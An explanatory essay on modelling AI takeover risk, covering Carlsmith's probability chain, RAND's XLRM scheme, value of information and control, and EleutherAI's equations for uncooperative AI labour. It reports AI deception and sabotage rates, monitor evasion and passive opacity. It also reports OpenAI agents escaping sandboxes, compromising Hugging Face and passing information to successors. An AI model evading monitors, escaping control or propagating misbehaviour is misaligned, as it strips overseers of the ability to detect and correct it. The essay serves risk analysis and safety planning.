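# What one actor can change in a model of AI takeover risk, and what it cannot

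## Takeover-risk models and the three kinds of quantity in them

An AI takeover occurs when AI systems gain decisive control over human affairs, suddenly or gradually, against the wishes of the people meant to oversee them. No takeover has happened, so researchers cannot estimate its likelihood from past cases. Instead, they write down what would have to be true for one to occur and reason from there. A takeover-risk model is an explicit account, in equations or a chain of conditions, of what makes a takeover more or less likely.

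Takeover is one of the ways people fear AI could lead to catastrophe. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) uses "threat model" to mean a systematic assessment of particular mechanisms that might lead there. He contrasts a power-seeking model, in which highly capable AI systems acquire power and use it to disempower or kill humanity, with a polycrisis model, in which disinformation, easier access to weapons, inequality and other harms make one another worse. Takeover-risk models are power-seeking models. They exclude, for example, a dictator who uses obedient AI systems to oppress a country, because those systems do what their overseers want. If a modeller assumes a claim about the future instead of arguing for it, the resulting risk estimate holds only if the claim is true. Bales calls such a model conditional, and every model discussed here is conditional.

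### Chains of conditions and systems of equations

The best-known chain of conditions comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), written at the funder Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power (such as research, strategy and persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand how gaining power would help those plans. Carlsmith made six claims about such systems for the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier claims are true.

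| Claim | Probability, given the earlier claims | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
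| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically cuts the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 5.1% |

Takeover in the sense used here is complete at claim 5. Claim 6 is a judgement about how bad it would be.

These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10% in May 2022, and he never thought the original 5% was stable. When he put low and high estimates into every row, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also listed ways the method can mislead. People find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier claims are true, so they may treat the claims as less connected than they are. They hesitate to give any claim a very high probability,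 so adding claims lowers the product. A catastrophe could also happen even if some of the claims are false, which makes the result a lower bound. As a check, he recast the argument as three claims, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is mild reassurance at best, because he already knew the six-claim answer.

Other experts would not accept his inputs. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, reviews opinion on "loss of control", in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. This is slightly broader than takeover, since a system could escape control without ruling anything. Some experts consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others consider them implausible,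 either because they think AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or because they think monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute to three questions: what future systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against human control, and in what settings people will deploy them. In February 2026 they judged the evidence insufficient to determine whether the abilities and tendencies of systems at the time would develop into a loss of control.

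A sceptic who trusts monitoring might put claim 5 in the table at 5% instead of 40%, leave the other estimates unchanged, and get a total of about 0.6%.

The chain has a further limitation for someone who wants to reduce the risk. Halving any one factor halves the product, so halving the probability of claim 3 looks exactly as good as halving that of claim 5, and the arithmetic doesn't show who could do either. Carlsmith expressly set aside the question of which interventions are available, so this is not a fault in his argument, but it matters to anyone who uses the chain for planning. The claims are also not separated by who decides what. His reasons for the 65% in claim 4 include the response to earlier, smaller accidents, pressure from markets and regulators, the large number of developers with very different levels of caution, and his pessimism about international coordination. That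 one percentage covers a company's decision to deploy, a government's decision to regulate and the conduct of the least careful developer.

A model can also be a system of equations, each giving the rate of change of one quantity as a function of the current values of all of them. Suppose that hidden misbehaviour by AI systems weakens the tools for detecting it, and that weaker detection lets more misbehaviour through. Whether this loop fades out, settles at some level or keeps growing depends on the strength of each link, and the modeller can calculate which will happen. In a chain, the modeller can only guess the end result and enter it as one probability. Carlsmith described loops that work the other way, in which accidents lead to recalls, new laws and agreements, but he conceded that these are hard to analyse in detail because they involve so many actors and feedbacks. EleutherAI's *dynamical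 models of ai governability* uses a system of equations to track the share of AI labour that works against human oversight. Such a system needs more inputs than a chain does, and many of them have little evidence behind them.

### The XLRM scheme

Planners in other fields have long had to choose under this combination of high stakes and disputed inputs, which they call deep uncertainty. Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out a way of organising such problems in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a study for RAND, the American policy research institute. Their test case was how to combine economic growth with a healthy environment over the twenty-first century. They sorted the material of an analysis into four groups, whose letters give the scheme its name:

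- X, exogenous uncertainties: factors outside the decision-makers' control that may nonetheless determine whether a strategy succeeds.
- L, policy levers: the near-term actions that make up the strategies under consideration.
- R, relationships: the ways in which the factors act on one another, usually in the form of computer code.
- M, measures: the standards by which decision-makers and other interested people rank the outcomes.

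In a model of AI takeover, X might contain the difficulty of making AI systems safe, L a budget for monitoring them, R the equations that connect the two, and M the probability of takeover, perhaps weighed against the benefits lost by being cautious.

The division between X and L does real work in the calculation. The RAND team did not look for the strategy that is best under one forecast. They looked for a robust one, and they measured robustness by regret:

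$$\text{Regret}_m(j,f) = \max_{j'} \text{Performance}_m(j',f) - \text{Performance}_m(j,f)$$

Here $j$ is a strategy built from the levers, $f$ is one possible future built from the uncertainties, and $m$ is a measure of success. Regret is how much worse a strategy does in a given future than the best strategy on the list would have done. A robust strategy has small regret across a wide range of futures and measures.

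The maximum runs over every strategy on the list, so including a strategy under L that the actor cannot carry out can distort the ranking of the ones it can. For example, an analysis for a single AI company might list "halve the pace of AI development worldwide" as a strategy. If it scores well, the analyst recommends something the company cannot do. If the analyst notices this but keeps the entry as a benchmark, the company's real options all show large regret in the futures where the company can do little, and those futures then dominate the comparison.

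The original study could largely avoid this problem because it was not written for a particular decision-maker. It invites readers to imagine a United Nations environmental summit using the analysis. Such a summit could reasonably treat a policy to make growth less polluting as a lever, but most of that lever is outside any one country's control.

The authors listed "future decisionmakers" among the uncertainties, along with what those people will know, value and be capable of. They described their search for policies that hold up against a range of later behaviour as in effect a use of computational game theory. AI strategy needs to treat current decision-makers the same way, because each company's levers are outside uncertainties for its rivals.

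A little notation makes the consequence clearer. Write the risk of takeover as

$$\text{risk} = R(a_1, a_2, \ldots, a_n, \theta)$$

where $a_1$ to $a_n$ are the choices of the $n$ actors and $\theta$ stands for the facts about the technology. An actor here is any body that decides as one, such as a government, an AI company or a funder. For actor 1, L is $a_1$ and everything else falls under X. For actor 2, L is $a_2$, and $a_1$ has moved into X. There is no single correct list of levers for the model as a whole, only a list for each actor.

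X now contains both the other actors' choices, $a_2$ to $a_n$, and $\theta$. Actor 1 controls neither, but the other actors might change their choices as part of a bargain, while nobody can change $\theta$ by bargaining. The category is worth splitting because an analyst who files both under "outside our control" overlooks what agreements could achieve.

### Three kinds of quantity

A lever is a quantity that a named actor can set or change by its own decision. One example is a company's spending on the staff, software and computing power it uses to monitor its AI systems for signs that they are deceiving people or getting around restrictions. The company's managers can double this budget without outside approval. The share of misbehaviour that the company catches is not a lever, because it also depends on how well the available monitoring methods work.

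A coordination-dependent quantity changes enough to matter only if several actors change course. The main example is the pace of the frontier, meaning how fast the most advanced AI systems improve. Suppose the frontier moves at the pace of the fastest developer, and three developers are moving at speeds of 10, 9 and 8. If the fastest alone drops to 5, the frontier continues at 9, so a company that halves its own speed slows the frontier by only a tenth. If all three drop to 5, the frontier slows by half. Real developers learn from and react to one another, so the true figures would differ, possibly in either direction, but the example shows that a company's ability to slow itself down is different from its ability to slow AI progress overall.

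A technological parameter is a fact about how the technology works, which the analyst takes as given. The usual example is the difficulty of alignment, meaning how hard it is to build an AI system whose goals do not conflict with what its developers and users intend. A company can spend money to learn more about this difficulty, and a treaty can allow more time to work on it, but neither can set how hard alignment is.

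Published models rarely keep these quantities separate. Claim 3 in Carlsmith's chain concerns what is hard to build, but it is not purely a technological parameter. He puts it no higher than 40% partly because he expects public backlash, regulation and liability to make doubtful systems less attractive to deploy. Courts and legislatures have some influence over that part of the estimate, which an analyst would overlook by treating the whole 40% as a fact of engineering.

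### Lead, safety tax and race

Three terms recur in arguments about who can change what. A lead is the time by which one developer or country is ahead of its nearest rival in AI capability. The safety tax is the extra cost or delay of building an AI system safely rather than as fast as possible. Carlsmith uses the related term "alignment tax" for the extra resources needed, or capability lost, when a developer uses a method of keeping a system from seeking power rather than a riskier approach. In a race, developers go faster or take less care than they otherwise would because each fears that another will get there first.

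A developer with a six-month lead and a safety tax of two months can finish its safety work and still be four months ahead. If the tax is nine months, the same developer finishes that work three months after its rival catches up. Strategists use the term "spending a lead" for slowing down while ahead and using the time for safety work until the rival catches up.

The developer does not fully control either its lead or the safety tax. The rival can shorten the lead by speeding up, copying or stealing. The value of a lead also depends on the technology. Carlsmith points out that when capabilities grow very quickly, a small lead in calendar time may give a large advantage in capability. The safety tax depends mostly on how hard alignment turns out to be, although research can lower it.

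Racing makes it harder for developers to take on the tax. Bengio and colleagues note that those who deploy AI systems may face pressure to invest less in safeguards, such as limits on what a system may access or do, when these are costly or slow to develop. Carlsmith similarly argues that, without strong coordination, a costly safety method puts more cautious actors at a competitive disadvantage. The developer with a six-month lead and a nine-month tax can take on the tax without falling behind only if research reduces it or its rivals agree to take it on too.

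## How to test whether a quantity is a lever for a given actor

The developer with the nine-month safety tax could slow down anyway and let its rival catch up. The effect on takeover risk would depend partly on how the rival responded, so an analyst has to consider other actors' responses to an actor's choice as well as the choice itself.

For any one actor, the risk function from the previous section shortens to

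$$\text{risk} = R(a, b, t)$$

Here $a$ is the actor's own choices, $b$ is the choices of all the other actors, and $t$ is the technological parameters, written earlier as $\theta$.

### The total effect of a move

Other actors watch what the actor does and may adjust. Write $\beta(a)$ for the choices they settle on once they have seen $a$. The risk after everyone has adjusted is $R(a, \beta(a), t)$, and the chain rule gives the effect of a small change in $a$:

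$$\frac{dR}{da} = \frac{\partial R}{\partial a} + \frac{\partial R}{\partial b}\cdot\frac{d\beta}{da}$$

The first term on the right is the direct effect, which is how the risk would change if nobody else did anything differently. The second term is the effect through others' responses. It multiplies how strongly the risk depends on the other actors' choices by how much those choices shift when this actor changes its own. The total effect is the sum of the two terms. There is no term for a change in the technology, $t$, because no actor can set it, but $t$ still helps determine how large the two terms are.

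Real moves are seldom small. For a move from $a$ to $a'$, after which the others go from $b$ to $b'$, the same split is

$$\underbrace{R(a',b,t)-R(a,b,t)}_{\text{direct effect}} + \underbrace{R(a',b',t)-R(a',b,t)}_{\text{effect through responses}}$$

Suppose two developers, A and B, are building advanced AI systems. A's systems cause a takeover with probability 10% and B's with probability 20%, independently of each other. These numbers are illustrative and are not estimates of anything. The world avoids a takeover only if both developers avoid causing one, so the total risk is

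$$1 - (1-0.10)(1-0.20) = 0.28$$

Now A halves its own risk to 5%, perhaps by testing its systems for longer before release.

| Situation | A's risk | B's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 20% | 28% |
| A halves its risk, B does not respond | 5% | 20% | 24% |
| A halves its risk, B races | 5% | 25% | 28.75% |
| A halves its risk, B copies A | 5% | 10% | 14.5% |

The direct effect is a fall of 4 percentage points. If B uses A's delay to get ahead by cutting its own testing, that response adds 4.75 points, for a total rise of 0.75 points. The world is then slightly less safe, even though A has made its own systems twice as safe. If B copies A instead, the response takes off a further 9.5 points, for a total fall of 13.5 points, more than three times the direct effect.

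Even mild racing by B can undo A's work. If B's risk rises above about 24.2%, the total ends up higher than it was at the start. Still, the possibility that B will race is not enough reason for A to do nothing. If A expects B either to carry on as before or to race and raise its risk to 25%, halving A's risk lowers the expected total as long as the probability of racing is below about 84%. If racing would raise B's risk to 40%, that threshold drops to about 21%.

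The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the two risks are independent. Suppose instead that anything that made A's systems take over would make B's do so too, for example because both developers rely on the same flawed safety method and B is careless in other ways. The total risk is then B's 20%, and A doesn't lower it by halving its own risk, even if B doesn't respond.

### Which way others respond

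Economists have studied the same problem for pollution. In *Global environmental problems*, Hoel (1991) analysed what happens when one country cuts its emissions on its own. Total emissions may rise. At best, they fall by less than that country's cut, because the other countries reduce theirs by less than they otherwise would.

Brandt and Nannerup (2013), in *Unilateral actions as signals of high damage costs*, found conditions under which one country's emissions cut leads others to cut more rather than less. In their model, each country knows privately whether pollution harms it a lot or a little, and the countries will later negotiate an agreement. A country may make an expensive cut before the talks begin. If the cut is so expensive that a country harmed only a little would not make it, the others conclude that pollution harms this country a lot, and they accept larger cuts in the agreement.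 Total emissions fall. The result depends on the talks taking place, on targets that reflect what the countries believe about one another by then, and on full compliance.

A developer hoping to send such a signal by slowing down would similarly need a negotiation ahead and rivals who would keep to its outcome. Its signal might be more persuasive than a country's in one respect, because A's discoveries about the dangers of its own systems probably apply to B's systems too, whereas one country's damage from pollution may be a poor guide to another's.

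Free-riding, in which one party relaxes because another has done the work, explains less in the two-developer example than it does for pollution. When A's risk is 10%, each extra point of risk from B adds 0.90 points to the total. When A's risk is 5%, each extra point adds 0.95, because A is less likely to have caused a takeover anyway. If B cared only about the total, A's caution would give it slightly more reason to be careful. B must therefore have another motive for racing, such as the profit or power it expects from being first. Competition can also leave each side waiting for the other to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models two firms whose progress raises the chance of a disaster that ruins both, and finds that a firm facing high risk prefers to stop only if its rival stops too.

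### Four questions about a candidate lever

An analyst can test whether a quantity is a lever for an actor by asking whether the actor can set it, how far the actor can move it and what that would take, whether other actors' responses would undo the change, and whether the change would last.

Decision analysis, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, offers a precise test of whether an actor can affect a quantity at all. Shachter and Heckerman (2010), in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, call an uncertain quantity $X$ unresponsive to a set of decisions if its value is the same whichever decision the actor takes:

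$$X[S, D_1] = X[S, D_2] \quad \text{for every state of the world } S \text{ and all decisions } D_1, D_2$$

They illustrate this with a medical treatment. Assigning a patient to a drug can change whether the patient takes it and, through that, whether the patient recovers. It can't change the patient's genes. If gene therapy becomes an available decision, the genes become responsive to the decisions. They had built this idea into their definition of cause in an earlier paper, and Heckerman and Shachter, in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, accept that causal claims may vary with the set of decisions available. An actor can likewise gain levers when it gains new options.

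The medical example also suggests checking the steps between an action and its outcome. The assignment cures the patient only if it changes whether the patient takes the drug. Similarly, a monitoring budget reduces takeover risk only if it changes what the company catches or deters.

Taken strictly, unresponsiveness excludes very little. A company's technical blog might speed up a rival by a day, which is enough to make the rival's pace responsive to the company's decisions. Analysts therefore need to know an actor's reach, meaning how far it can move a quantity at a cost it would accept. For a quantity $x$ and a maximum acceptable cost $C$,

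$$\text{reach} = \max_{a'} \left|x(a') - x(a)\right| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{cost}(a') \le C$$

An actor that reduces a risk gives up time and some of its lead as well as money, and each further reduction may require much more than the last. A few extra months of testing might take A's risk from 10% to 5%, while getting from 5% to 1% takes years, so a single figure for reach can mislead unless it comes with what the actor must give up to achieve it. Even unlimited reach over one quantity may not reduce the total much. If A eliminated its own risk completely and B did not respond, the total would fall only from 28% to 20%. If B eliminated its own risk instead, the total would fall to 10%.

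The total effect shows whether a change still helps after others respond. When B races, A's own risk remains at 5%, so a report on A's safety programme would record a complete success. The analyst therefore has to check $R$ as well as the quantity the actor set out to change.

An analyst who puts "OpenAI slows down" into a model also has to specify how much of its work slows, and for how long. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its frontier-model development after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI could order this pause without anyone else's agreement, but the rest of its work continued, and it had released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, by the time of the report on 9 September.

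All the answers depend on the time allowed. In a week, a company can move computing power from training new systems to monitoring existing ones. In a year, it can hire people who know how to use that computing power. Over five or ten years, a funder might build up a research field whose methods lower the safety tax. Rivals also take time to respond. If B takes six months to change course and then races, an analyst looking three months ahead would put the total risk at 24%, and one looking a year ahead would put it at 28.75%.

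Which quantities belong to $a$ and which to $b$ depends on the actor. From A's position, B's risk belongs to $b$. For a government with authority over both developers, the rules that both must follow belong to $a$. If it could make each developer halve its risk, the total risk would be 14.5%, even if B would not have followed A's example. A government with authority over only A cannot do this, and a rule that makes A safer could set off the same race as A's own decision would.

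### Value of information and value of control

RAND uses the phrase "exogenous uncertainties" for factors whose values decision-makers don't know and can't control. Factors often have only one of these properties. A company may know the exact day a rival will release a system but be unable to change the date. It can also set its own monitoring budget without knowing how much misbehaviour the monitoring will catch.

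In decision analysis, the value of information is the most a decision-maker should pay to learn a quantity before choosing what to do, and the value of control is the most it should pay to set that quantity. Shachter and Heckerman imagine buying control from a wizard, and they call the value of information by its older name, "value of clairvoyance."

For a quantity $x$ that has no causes within the model, the two values are

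$$\text{VoI}(x) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}(V \mid a, x)\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}(V \mid a)$$

$$\text{VoC}(x) = \max_x \max_a \mathbb{E}(V \mid a, x) - \max_a \mathbb{E}(V \mid a)$$

$V$ is how good the outcome is for the decision-maker, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average weighted by probability. A decision-maker with information learns $x$ and then picks the best action for it, so the formula averages over the possible values of $x$. With control, the decision-maker also picks the best $x$. The outcome under the best $x$ is at least as good as the average outcome, so control over such a quantity is worth at least as much as information about it.

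Suppose a company thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. It can keep its ordinary monitoring or pay for heavy monitoring, and it considers the added cost as bad as a 3-percentage-point increase in takeover risk. No other actor responds to its choice. These numbers are also illustrative.

| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with ordinary monitoring | 2% | 30% | 16% |
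| Risk with heavy monitoring | 1% | 20% | 10.5% |
| Risk with heavy monitoring, plus its cost | 4 points | 23 points | 13.5 points |

The difficulty of alignment has the largest effect on risk here. Under ordinary monitoring, it changes the risk by 28 points, while the choice of monitoring changes the average risk by 5.5 points. Without further information, the company should choose heavy monitoring, which is 2.5 points better than ordinary monitoring after subtracting its cost.

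If the company could first find out how hard alignment is, it would keep ordinary monitoring in the easy case, for a loss of 2 points, and use heavy monitoring in the hard case, for a loss of 23. Its average loss would be 12.5 points, 1 point less than without the information, so the information is worth 1 point. Making alignment easy would reduce the loss to 2 points, so control over alignment difficulty would be worth 11.5 points, but no one has that control. The company can gain a net 2.5 points from heavy monitoring, and a perfect study of alignment difficulty would be worth up to 1 point more.

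Information about a parameter can be worthless even when the parameter matters enormously. If the penalty for heavy monitoring were only half a point, the company would want it whether alignment was easy or hard, so a study would not change what it did. The textbook section *The Value of Information and Control* gives the general rule that information has zero value when the best action is the same whatever the decision-maker observes. The value also can't be negative, because the decision-maker can ignore what it learns.

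A real study would sometimes be wrong. With heavy monitoring back at 3 points, a study that gives the right answer four times out of five is worth only 0.1 points, a tenth of the value of a perfect one. A study that is right three times out of four is worth nothing, because the company should use heavy monitoring even after a result of "easy". *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations* (Matheson and Matheson, 2005) treats information and control as two kinds of intervention and warns that, for both, a perfect intervention may be worth a great deal when a somewhat imperfect one is worth little. A funder who calculates the value of knowing exactly how hard alignment is, and then pays for a rough measure of it, could get much less value than they calculated.

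The value of control can be large even for variables nobody can change, which limits its use in planning. *Agent Incentives* (2021), which studies what an AI agent has reason to observe or influence, addresses this problem with a narrower version that covers only variables the agent's decision can influence. A takeover-risk model needs the same restriction for each actor. The 11.5 points in the example measure how much the company would benefit if alignment were easy, but the company can't choose that, so the figure doesn't help it draw up a budget.

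An actor's intervention may change more than the actor intended. Shachter and Heckerman give the example of a system upgrade that fixes old bugs and introduces new ones. Similarly, a company that uses one AI system to watch the others may catch more misbehaviour, but it also has one more AI system that could misbehave. An analyst has to include both consequences to find the direct effect of that decision on $R$.

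Controlling a warning sign can make it useless as evidence. In an example from *The Value of Information and Control*, someone must decide whether to report a fire, and smoke helps them judge whether there is one. The expected value is −22.6. If the person can make or remove smoke but can't see the fire, the value drops to −23.2, because smoke no longer provides any evidence. A company could lose evidence in the same way by training its AI systems until its misbehaviour monitor stops raising alarms. The number of alarms would fall whether the systems had stopped misbehaving or had learned to avoid detection. The company needs a more accurate monitor, and setting the alarm rate to zero does not provide one.

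### Why a sensitivity ranking is not a ranking of interventions

A sensitivity analysis shows how much a model's result changes when its inputs change. Analysts often present it as a tornado diagram, in which each input has a horizontal bar showing how far the result moves as that input goes from a low value to a high one. The input with the longest bar is not necessarily the most important one to work on.

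The length of a bar depends on how strongly the input affects the result and on the range the analyst chose for it. The range for a technological parameter reflects uncertainty about its value, while the range for a lever should reflect how far the actor can move it. A diagram of the monitoring example would put alignment difficulty at the top, with a bar of 28 points, because the company doesn't know whether alignment is easy or hard. Learning more about the difficulty would shorten the bar but wouldn't make alignment easier.

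Sensitivity measures can be a poor guide even to what is worth studying. Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, objected that the measures used in medical decisions reflected how likely the best choice was to change but not how much the patient would gain from the change. They proposed using the value of information instead, because it reflects both.

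Felli and Hazen (1999), in *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis*, then reworked a published comparison of treatments for a throat cancer. The original analysts had found that surgery followed by radiation was best, at 108 quality-adjusted weeks of survival, and had judged that choice at least somewhat sensitive to five parameters. Felli and Hazen gave the model's parameters probability distributions and simulated the value of knowing each one exactly. Knowing any one of the five was worth less than 1.2% of the 108 weeks, or about nine days. The parameter most worth knowing was the chance of disease-free survival after radiation, which was not among the five. The comparison is a little unfair to the older methods, since that parameter doesn't appear in any of the original sensitivity tests that Felli and Hazen list, and they chose the distributions themselves. Still, it shows that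 the order of the bars can differ from the order of what is worth learning in a real decision.

Ranking quantities by the value of information still only identifies what to study. For example, EleutherAI wants researchers to measure how readily misbehaving AI systems pass on their traits, which is one of the most influential parameters in its model. But it looks mainly to monitoring and repair to improve the outcome.

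Analysts using models that generate thousands of random scenarios can also make the mistake of recommending that an actor lower a quantity just because it is low in the scenarios that end well. Shachter and Heckerman show the problem with income tax. Someone who could choose to pay no tax would have more money, but someone who learns that they will pay no tax has quite possibly lost their job. Similarly, companies might make few emergency repairs to their AI systems in the safest scenarios because the systems rarely misbehave there. Stopping repairs would not make a company's systems misbehave less often.

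An analyst can still use the same model to rank interventions. For each actor, the analyst replaces each quantity's uncertainty range with the actor's reach, lets the other actors respond, and subtracts the cost. In the monitoring example, alignment difficulty drops to the bottom of the list because the company has no reach over it, and heavy monitoring moves to the top. In the two-developer example, A's decision to halve its risk now scores anywhere from −13.5 to +0.75 points, depending on B, instead of a single −4. A would decide against halving its risk if it knew that B was going to race, so finding out how B would respond before committing has some value to A.

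## A published model taken apart: EleutherAI's model of AI governability

The probabilities in the two-developer example were invented, but in 2026 EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published a model whose inputs come from measurements of real AI systems where possible. David Johnston specified the model, directed the work and made the final judgements, while AI systems gathered most of the evidence and handled the derivations. The model is about whether the AI labour that builds the next generation of AI comes to work mostly with human oversight or mostly against it, which is a narrower question than whether AI takes over.

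Companies already use AI systems to build AI systems. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reported that internal models increasingly shape and monitor the development of their successors, and that the share of OpenAI's computing power used for writing internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months. If some of these systems worked against oversight, they could weaken the tools people use to check later ones.

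### Two pools of labour and what connects them

The model divides the AI labour that builds AI into cooperative and uncooperative shares. It counts tasks rather than systems, so a system that misbehaves in 5% of its tasks contributes to both. A task is uncooperative if a sufficiently mature later audit of the same system in the same setting would flag it. Strictly, the model covers only behaviour that also tends to reproduce itself in later systems, for example by influencing their training data.

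Five things connect the two shares:

- Leakage is uncooperative work that people or cooperative AI systems produce by accident. A team might reward a new system for passing tests and unintentionally teach it to cheat on them.
- Self-propagation is how well uncooperative labour reproduces itself compared with cooperative labour. A value of 1 means that they do equally well.
- Monitoring is the accumulated stock of audits, detectors and similar tools that cover known kinds of misbehaviour.
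- Evasion is the accumulated stock of whatever keeps misbehaviour hidden. Uncooperative AI produces some of it on purpose. The rest, called passive opacity, appears without anyone trying, because larger and more automated systems are harder to check.
- The fix rate is how quickly developers turn a documented problem into one they can intercept.

EleutherAI assumes that leakage runs only one way, so carelessness can make a cooperative system's successor uncooperative but never the opposite. Labour therefore returns to the cooperative pool only when developers fix something. Some fixes recover the labour, as when a company retrains a system and puts it back to work, while others destroy it, as when a filter throws away a bad output.

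### The equations

The model's clock measures the growth of AI labour instead of months. One unit of time passes whenever total AI labour grows by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. Human labour is fixed in the model, so it shrinks as a proportion of the total, and in the long run it drops out. Without it, and with self-propagation at 1, the uncooperative share $q$ changes according to

$$q' = \gamma\left(\frac{(1-X)\,G}{F} - q\right), \qquad G = k(1-q) + q, \qquad F = 1 - dXG$$

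$k$ is leakage, and $X$ is the fraction of misbehaviour that developers have found and fixed. $G$ is the uncooperative work on its way into the next generation, which is leakage from the cooperative share plus what the uncooperative share reproduces of itself. Developers intercept a fraction $X$ of $G$ and destroy a fraction $d$ of what they intercept, so total production $F$ is slightly below 1. The turnover rate $\gamma$ affects how fast the shares change but not where they settle.

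$X$ depends on three stocks, each measured per unit of AI labour: documented problems that nobody has fixed yet ($b$), fixed problems ($s$) and evasion ($e$).

$$b' = \frac{m(1-q)}{F} - rb - b, \qquad s' = rb - s, \qquad e' = c_0 + \frac{a\,m\,q}{F} - e$$

$$X = \frac{s}{b+s+e}$$

The productivity of monitoring is $m$, the fix rate is $r$, and $c_0$ is the passive opacity that comes with each unit of new automation. The parameter $a$ is the evasion produced by a unit of uncooperative labour relative to the monitoring produced by a unit of cooperative labour. The last term of each equation subtracts the stock, because growth in AI labour spreads a fixed stock more thinly. Developers must therefore keep adding coverage to stop it from falling.

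Setting all the rates of change to zero gives the point where the system settles:

$$q = \frac{(1-X)\,G}{F}, \qquad X = \frac{r}{1+r}\cdot\frac{1-q}{(1-q) + cF + aq}, \qquad c = \frac{c_0}{m}$$

The first fraction in $X$ is the proportion of documented problems that developers have fixed. The second is observability, the proportion of misbehaviour that they have documented.

### Central values and the evidence for them

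| Quantity | Central value | Basis | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour observed today | 2.5% of tasks | OpenAI's monitors found deception rates from about 4.8% down to 1.6% across successive models; Google DeepMind found sabotage in 2–3% of simulated runs | The sabotage rate fell to fractions of a percent in more natural scenarios |
| Observability today | 50% | Experimental monitors catch about 30% to 90% of hidden side tasks | No direct measurement |
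| Leakage, $k$ | 0.062 | The value that reproduces today's estimated uncooperative share and its trend | Derived mainly from human-led development, then applied to AI-led development |
| Self-propagation | 1 | Symmetry between the two pools | Almost no data |
| Evasion advantage, $a$ | 2 | A guess that uncooperative AI would put more effort into the contest | Could plausibly be 10 |
| Relative passive opacity, $c$ | About 1 | An assumption that observability would hold at 50% if cooperative labour stayed dominant | No direct evidence that it would |
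| Fix rate, $r$ | 1.27 | Misbehaviour scores in five Anthropic model reports, which halve about every four months | The audits give scores, not rates of misbehaviour |
| Destroyed fraction, $d$ | 0.7 | A rule of thumb about filters and retraining | No measurement, though the results depend on it only weakly |

Dividing the observed 2.5% by an observability of 50% (the share of misbehaviour that monitors catch) gives today's true uncooperative share, 5%. Several other entries depend on this estimate. If monitors catch only 30% of misbehaviour, the same observations imply a share of about 8%, and the leakage needed to explain it rises too. The estimated leakage also rises with the fix rate, because if developers fix more misbehaviour, it takes more leakage to explain what remains.

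For self-propagation, EleutherAI relies partly on the "strategy-stealing" argument, which holds that each side can copy whatever methods work for the other. It also notes that evaluators found in 2025 that frontier systems could not yet replicate autonomously in the wild, although replication is only one way for a trait to spread. Later events make self-propagation harder to dismiss. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reported that OpenAI agents that had escaped their isolated environments passed information to later generations of agents, and that some gave up their remaining computing resources to collect information for others. Misbehaviour can therefore outlast the agent that started it. But the report does not show that those agents changed how a later model was trained, and one episode gives no basis for choosing between 0.9 and 1.1.

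That difference has a large effect in the steady-state equations. If self-propagation rises from 1 to about 1.04, they have no steady state below a 100% uncooperative share. Raising leakage from 0.062 to about 0.081 has the same effect. EleutherAI derives a range of 0.062 to 0.083 for leakage from human labour, so a value near the top of that range would produce full takeover in the model if it also applied to AI labour. The equations are this sensitive because a larger uncooperative share gives developers more to catch, but also produces more evasion and leaves less cooperative labour to do the catching. These effects nearly cancel, so a small extra inflow raises the share a long way before the system balances again.

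### The default path

With the central values, the uncooperative share settles at about 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk and admits that the exact line is somewhat arbitrary. Readers can check the 25% by putting $q = 0.251$ into the equations:

- Observability is $0.749/(0.749 + 0.961 + 0.502) = 0.339$.
- The fixed fraction is $X = 0.559 \times 0.339 = 0.189$.
- Uncooperative work before interception is $G = 0.062 \times 0.749 + 0.251 = 0.297$.
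- Total production is $F = 1 - 0.7 \times 0.189 \times 0.297 = 0.961$.
- The share that results is $0.811 \times 0.297 / 0.961 = 0.251$, the value put in.

Developers in this world would document only about a third of the misbehaviour, down from half today. They would observe it in about 8.5% of tasks, but it would occur in 25%.

The share rises slowly at first, and there is no single moment at which people hand over control. Human labour starts at five times AI labour. If AI labour doubles every five months, the two become equal after about a year. The share passes 10% about 1.4 years after that point and 20% more than five years after it.

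EleutherAI also ran the model many times with seven inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The share stayed below 10% in 35% of the runs. Among those that ended above 20%, the median run crossed 20% about 1.4 years after parity, and the fastest tenth crossed it around parity. The 35% depends on the ranges EleutherAI chose, so it is not a measured probability of safety. For example, 18% of the draws took leakage from a separate range of 0.22 to 0.95, to allow for the possibility that alignment is very hard. Halving that 18% would produce more safe runs from the same equations.

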